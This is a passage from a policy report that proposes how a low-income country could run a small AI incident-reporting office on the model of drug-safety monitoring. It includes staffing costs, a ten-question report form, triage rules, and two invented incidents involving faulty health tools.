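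Evaluation funding could also leave the same gaps as disease funding. If each funder pays consultants to assess its own projects, a country may have ten reports in ten formats and nobody who can compare them. Ampadu and colleagues recommended that the WHO and the Global Fund set aside a fixed share of their medicines spending for safety monitoring and the upkeep of the system. A similar reserve of 2% of AI funding would be worth $7 million to $12 million a year across all the countries concerned. That is a small sum, but it would pay for a few salaries in each of the poorest countries, which is more than most of them have now.

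Funders also cannot guarantee long-term support. Galdon Clavell and Magaard present the Demographic and Health Surveys as a model. The US aid agency USAID financed the surveys from 1984, and they gave some 90 countries comparable health data. The US government halted the programme in early 2025 as it dismantled USAID. Free access to AI models carries a similar risk. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic mobility in poorer countries, part of it in credits for using Anthropic's models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the money but worry about what happens to services built on those models when the subsidy ends. A grant agreement could require a plan for that, including who will pay for evaluation afterwards.

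Even well-designed funding conditions would apply only to systems that funders pay for, which could include a ministry's dosing tool, a welfare scoring system or a charity's chatbot for mothers. They would not have covered Grok, because no development bank had financed it.

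## A worked design for a country of 30 million people

This section uses an invented country with 30 million people, no AI law, and a government that has agreed to pay five officials to deal with AI incidents. A dagger (†) marks each further invented number. Deadlines and quotas are proposals, and every number in the two test incidents is invented.

The office gets $150,000† a year. Salaries take $75,000†, phone lines and text messages $25,000†, travel for investigations $20,000†, local tests $20,000† and a share in a regional analyst $10,000†. As a rough comparison, seven African countries asked the US President's Malaria Initiative in 2009 for $100,000 to $700,000 each over three years for drug safety monitoring, according to *A situational analysis of pharmacovigilance plans*. That is about $33,000 to $233,000 a year, at 2009 prices.

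Salaries come from the regular government budget, because drug safety work has often stopped when a donor left. Of 52 people Menang and colleagues surveyed about their national systems, 34 said there would be no drug safety work without outside money. Donors can pay for the tests, because the office could keep running for a year without them.

### Where the office sits

The office sits inside the medicines regulator, next to the drug safety centre, because Eritrea's centre gained influence from having a regulator that reports directly to the health minister. The first reports will also mostly concern health, and the drug safety staff already know how to judge a suspected harm. The telecoms regulator would be a sensible alternative, since it can block a service. However, medicines regulators often depend on fees from drug companies (Uganda's gets 98.25% of its income this way), and the companies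 may object to paying for AI work.

The office has no legal powers, so it relies on other government bodies to act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that existing authorities may be able to deal with risks that incident reports reveal, without new powers specific to AI. In this design, the health ministry can tell public clinics to stop using a tool, the central bank can order a bank to correct its software, and the telecoms regulator can block a service. The head of the office signs a one-page agreement with each of them, naming the person who takes the office's calls and the deadline for an answer.

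The other four officials are two case officers with clinical training, an engineer, and a clerk who runs the phone line. Each learns a colleague's job, because reports fell sharply when one officer left Eswatini's tuberculosis programme. The office grows in three stages.

| Stage | Work | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | List the AI tools in public clinics, with a phone number for each site, and start checking foreign alerts | The office can reach nine in ten listed clinics within a day |
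| Months 7–18 | Take reports from clinics and phone helplines, and run the first local tests | Nine in ten reporters hear back on time for six months |
| From month 19 | Take reports from banks and consumer bodies, and send data to the regional analyst | None |

The list comes first because alerts are of little use without it.

### Who sends reports

The design collects reports through people the public already talks to, because Ghanaian patients told doctors about drug reactions far more often than they told the regulator. Almost every health facility in Ghana has a staff member chosen by management to pass on drug reports, according to *Safety monitoring of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine*. In the invented country, this person also passes on AI reports, and hospitals add a question about advice from a phone to the admission form. Telecom helplines and the central bank's complaints desk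 ask callers whether a machine was involved. Anyone can also report by text message without an internet connection, as people in Tanzania can for medicines.

Once a month the clerk compares the number of reports each channel's staff say they sent with the number that arrived. This is meant to catch reports that get held up on the way, like the drug reports that piled up in the district office in Ho. *Baseline assessment of pharmacovigilance activities in four sub-Saharan African countries* (Tiemersma, Ali and colleagues, 2021) found that Nigeria's tuberculosis programme received 1,210 reports in 2017 and forwarded 156 to the medicines regulator.

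The clerk also phones contact persons who have sent nothing, and the case officers visit only if the calls fail. *Promoting adverse drug reaction reporting* gives the costs of several ways to increase reporting of adverse drug reactions. An approach based on phone calls cost €400 to set up and €800 to run, while one based on training cost €200 to set up and €2,500 to run.

### The report form

Published templates require much more information than a nurse can supply. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template with about 30 fields, which appears to make the model's version compulsory. The schema in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) also has 30. This form has ten, and the office collects the remaining information.

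| | Question | How to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What happened? | In your own words and any language. You do not have to explain why |
| 2 | When? | Date and time, marked exact, rough or unknown |
| 3 | Where? | Town or village and district, and the clinic, bank or school if there was one |
| 4 | What gave the answer or made the decision? | App, website, phone number or organisation, or "don't know". Clinics add their account name |
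| 5 | What did you type or say, and what came back? | A screenshot, or the words as you remember them, and the language |
| 6 | Who came to harm, or might have? | Age, sex and number of people, without names |
| 7 | What was the harm? | Death, hospital stay, other illness or injury, loss of money or a service, exposure of private details, distress, nothing yet, other |
| 8 | Is anyone still using it? | Yes, no or don't know |
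| 9 | Whom have you told? | The company, a clinic, the police, someone else or nobody |
| 10 | How can the office reach you, and may it show your report to the company? | A phone number, and yes or no |

The options "exact", "rough" and "unknown" come from Sidhu and colleagues, who want first reports to allow for uncertainty. The first question leaves out the cause because most Ugandan health workers would report a drug reaction only if they were sure of it. The time and the account name let a developer find the conversation in its logs. The answer "nothing yet" lets people report near misses.

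### Act now, investigate or store

A case officer reads each report on the day it arrives and puts it in one of three groups. If the report is about a sick child, the officer needs to know how bad the harm could be and whether people are still using the system. Agarwal and Nene's four severity levels would not help much here, because they measure how much of a network has failed, from a brief slowdown to a nationwide outage.

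| Group | Which reports | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | Death or serious injury has happened or easily could, and people are still using the system | The engineer tries to reproduce the fault the same day, and the head calls the authority that can act |
| Investigate | Serious harm from a system no longer in use, three similar reports within 90 days, or signs that a system treats a whole group of people wrongly | A case officer starts within ten working days |
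| Store | Everything else, including reports with no identifiable product | The officers reread the whole store every quarter |

An officer who is unsure which of two groups a report belongs in puts it in the more urgent one. The design relies on rereading reports instead of statistics because a few dozen reports are too few for statistical analysis.

One attentive person's report can be enough to act on. PAVIA describes an Ethiopian nurse who noticed that some tuberculosis patients vomited right after eating a nutritional paste. The regulator found salmonella in the batch and destroyed it. For cases that take longer, the officers ask two questions that Tanzania's regulator uses: did others at the same place come to harm after using the product, and did people who had not used it come to the same harm?

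### Replies, partners and tests

Every reporter gets a text message within two working days, with a report number and the group the report is in. A second message follows when the case closes, or after 30 days, and explains what the office did, even if it only stored the report. Eritrea's centre sends quick feedback and receives many reports, but such feedback is rare. None of the four countries that Tiemersma and colleagues visited in 2018 gave reporters individual feedback, and in Iran 8.2% of reporters received an acknowledgement and feedback (Khalili, Sharifi and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluation of Pharmacovigilance System in Iran*). Clinics also get a monthly chart comparing how much each has reported. Eswatini's tuberculosis programme sent one to its 14 clinics by WhatsApp, and reports rose.

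Six† countries share the regional analyst, who receives a copy of all reports each month, without the reporter's details or the name of the town. The analyst counts reports across countries, since one small country will seldom have enough for a statistical signal. When the engineer reproduces a fault, it goes to the analyst the same day. The analyst also helps with hard cases, as the Dutch drug safety centre did when Eswatini investigated high blood sugar in patients taking dolutegravir. Eswatini then changed its HIV guideline so that clinics check patients for risk factors first.

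Four officials share the job of watching for faults found elsewhere.

| What to check | How often | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Notices from suppliers and developers of the listed tools | Monday and Thursday | Engineer |
| Each listed clinic tool's answers to the same ten questions | Monday and Thursday | Engineer |
| The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, by product name | Weekly | Clerk |
| Messages from neighbouring countries and the regional analyst | On arrival | Case officer on duty |
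| Findings from the European Commission, the UK AI Security Institute and METR | Monthly | Head |

Checking twice a week limits the delay to about four days, whereas African regulators took a median of 43 days to act on rosiglitazone. Before passing on a notice, the engineer checks that the local product is the one it describes.

The office runs up to three local tests a year. The head picks systems that could do serious harm and that nobody else is testing, usually ones that work in local languages or inform local decisions. In the first year, one test compares a health chatbot's answers to 300 questions in the largest local language and in English. Another compares a welfare scoring system's predictions with what happened to the applicants. The office leaves the third test open until it finds a subject in the incident reports. Companies and donors have no vote on what to test, because technology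 companies are already suspected of influencing what African governments treat as urgent.

### When five people are too few

If each official works 220† days a year and has six† useful hours a day, the office has 6,600 hours a year. Half of those hours go to work that does not depend on the number of reports.

| Fixed work | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Running the office | 900† |
| Calling, visiting and training the channels | 1,000† |
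| Three local tests | 600† |
| Keeping the list of tools | 300† |
| Foreign alerts and regular checks | 300† |
| Regional calls and quarterly rereading | 200† |
| Total | 3,300 |

The other 3,300 hours go on reports. Reading, recording and answering one takes an hour†. One report in ten† needs an investigation of another 15 hours†, and one in a hundred† needs urgent action that takes 50†. The average is therefore

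1 + 0.10 × 15 + 0.01 × 50 = 3 hours per report

and the office can handle 1,100 reports a year, or five each working day. That is 37 per million people.

Filing a report is quicker. In Swiss hospitals, a trained pharmacist needed a median of eight minutes to prepare and send an adverse drug reaction report, according to *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*.

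Nobody knows how many AI reports to expect, but Tiemersma and colleagues give the drug reporting rates of three African countries in about 2017.

| | Reports per million | Reports in a country of 30 million | Hours needed | Share of the 3,300 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (as in Tanzania) | 4.8 | 144 | 432 | 13% |
| Middle (as in Nigeria) | 11.7 | 351 | 1,053 | 32% |
| High (as in Eswatini) | 187 | 5,610 | 16,830 | 510% |

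A new AI office would probably start below the low rate, with a few dozen reports. Its five staff could easily handle the middle rate, but they would need about ten more colleagues at the high rate. A campaign that made the public as willing to report AI harm as Eswatini's clinics are to report drug reactions would therefore overwhelm the office.

Small changes in workload or staffing change this limit a lot. If two reports in ten need investigating, the office can handle only 733 a year. If one official leaves and the fixed work stays the same, it can handle 660. Even these figures may be optimistic. The centres in Eswatini and Ethiopia received only 224 and 706 reports a year, but their workload kept them from entering all of them in their main database. In Eswatini, however, the government was paying for only one half-time post.

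When reports exceed five a day for a month, the office drops the local tests, which frees time for 200 more reports a year. It also brings in student interns to enter data, as Nigeria's regulator did. It cuts replies to reporters last, because people who hear nothing back are likely to stop reporting.

### Incident one: the wrong spoon

A charity runs a health chatbot for parents. After an update, the chatbot starts translating "teaspoon" into a local language with a word that means a small spoon in most of the country but a large porridge-serving spoon in one northern district. The chatbot's recipe for a rehydration drink for children with diarrhoea calls for half a teaspoon of salt in a litre of water. Parents in that district add several times too much salt, which can cause seizures.

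Six weeks later, a nurse there asks the mother of a baby with fits whether she followed advice from a phone, and the mother shows her the chat. The nurse texts a report. The clerk, who comes from the capital, sees nothing wrong with the recipe. The case officer still puts the report under "act now" because the baby is in hospital and other parents are using the chatbot. The officer then phones the nurse, who explains the problem with the spoon.

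By evening the engineer has tried ten times and received the same word each time. The charity, whose number is on the list, switches off the recipe and tells parents to use ready-made sachets. The office texts every clinic in the district, and local radio reads out a warning. The next day the clinics find four more children with the same symptoms. The regional analyst warns a neighbouring country where people speak the same language, and the nurse receives her second message.

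All of this depended on the nurse's question. If each case had the same 6% chance of reaching the office as a typical drug reaction, the chance that at least one of the five did would be about 27%. About 50 children would have to fall sick for the office to have a 95% chance of hearing of one. The design will probably miss a harm this local unless the admission question raises reporting far above the usual level. The office's language test could also miss the fault if every tester came from the capital, so the office should recruit testers from several districts.

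### Incident two: pounds for kilograms

At nine on a Tuesday morning, a foreign developer releases a new version of the model behind the dosing tool used in 400 public clinics. The tool starts to read children's weights as pounds, so it treats a 20-kilogram child as weighing 9 kilograms and suggests less than half the right dose.

Nurses notice the problem, and by noon the office has 260 reports. The clerk puts them all in one case, spends five minutes on each and sends everyone the same reply, which takes about 22 hours. At an hour each, the reports would take three and a half weeks, because the office normally has 75 hours a week for them. The engineer reproduces the fault by eleven. At half past twelve, with the health ministry's agreement, the office texts all 400 clinics to use the paper dosing chart.

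The developer's repair arrives before the clinics open on Wednesday. If each clinic's six appointments are spread evenly over an eight-hour day, about 1,050 children received the wrong dose before half past twelve, and the warning spared the other 1,350. The warning gives the hours of the fault, so the clinics can find the 1,050 and treat them again.

The same model answers health questions on two million private phones. The office can ask radio stations to broadcast a warning, but nobody can trace the parents who followed the advice. A smaller error, such as recommending doses 10% too low, might produce no reports. The engineer would probably catch it on Thursday if one of the ten questions was about a dose.

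The office would miss some harms entirely. A bank's software could refuse loans unfairly for years, and one test a year covers very few such systems. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's records, none of the five could detect it. When a foreign developer refuses to hand over its logs, the office may have to mark the case "unassessable".

### A portal created by law

The government could instead spend the same $150,000 on a national website for AI incidents, and on a lawyer and three officials to enforce a law that makes companies report to it. The one large advantage is that the state could demand the logs it lacks in the other design.

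But the law has to pass first. Ampadu and colleagues found one African drug safety law still unfinished after 12 years, and the portal would collect little in the meantime. Once it opened, the nurse with the baby might never find it. Many pharmacists around Accra still blamed a lack of paper forms for not reporting after their regulator had moved reporting online. The portal would do better in the second incident if the developer obeyed a small country's law, which would require it to send its own account of the fault.

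The portal is the better choice if a bill is already close to passing, if the main worry is banks and phone companies that need a local licence, and if the regulator has collected fines from companies before. It also suits a country whose market is too large for foreign companies to abandon, though a country of 30 million people is a borderline case.

### No office at all

The government could also rely entirely on foreign findings. One health ministry official, paid $15,000†, would read the notices and pass them to clinics. The remaining $135,000 would pay for nine nurses at the same salary, and nurses are far more certain to save lives than an incident office is.

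Foreign findings would not have included the spoon. In the second incident, the repair would have arrived on Wednesday anyway, but all 2,400 children treated on Tuesday would have received the wrong dose. Clinics could trace those children only if the developer published the times of the fault and the official passed those times on.

Reliance is better where public services use few AI tools, and where people mostly use AI in a language that foreign evaluators test thoroughly, such as French or Spanish. It is also better where the state can pay only one official, who would have 1,320 hours a year. That is enough to keep the list of tools, check alerts and warn clinics, but not to promise every reporter a reply. If more money came later, the state should first add the question to the hospital admission form, with someone to answer the nurses who use it.
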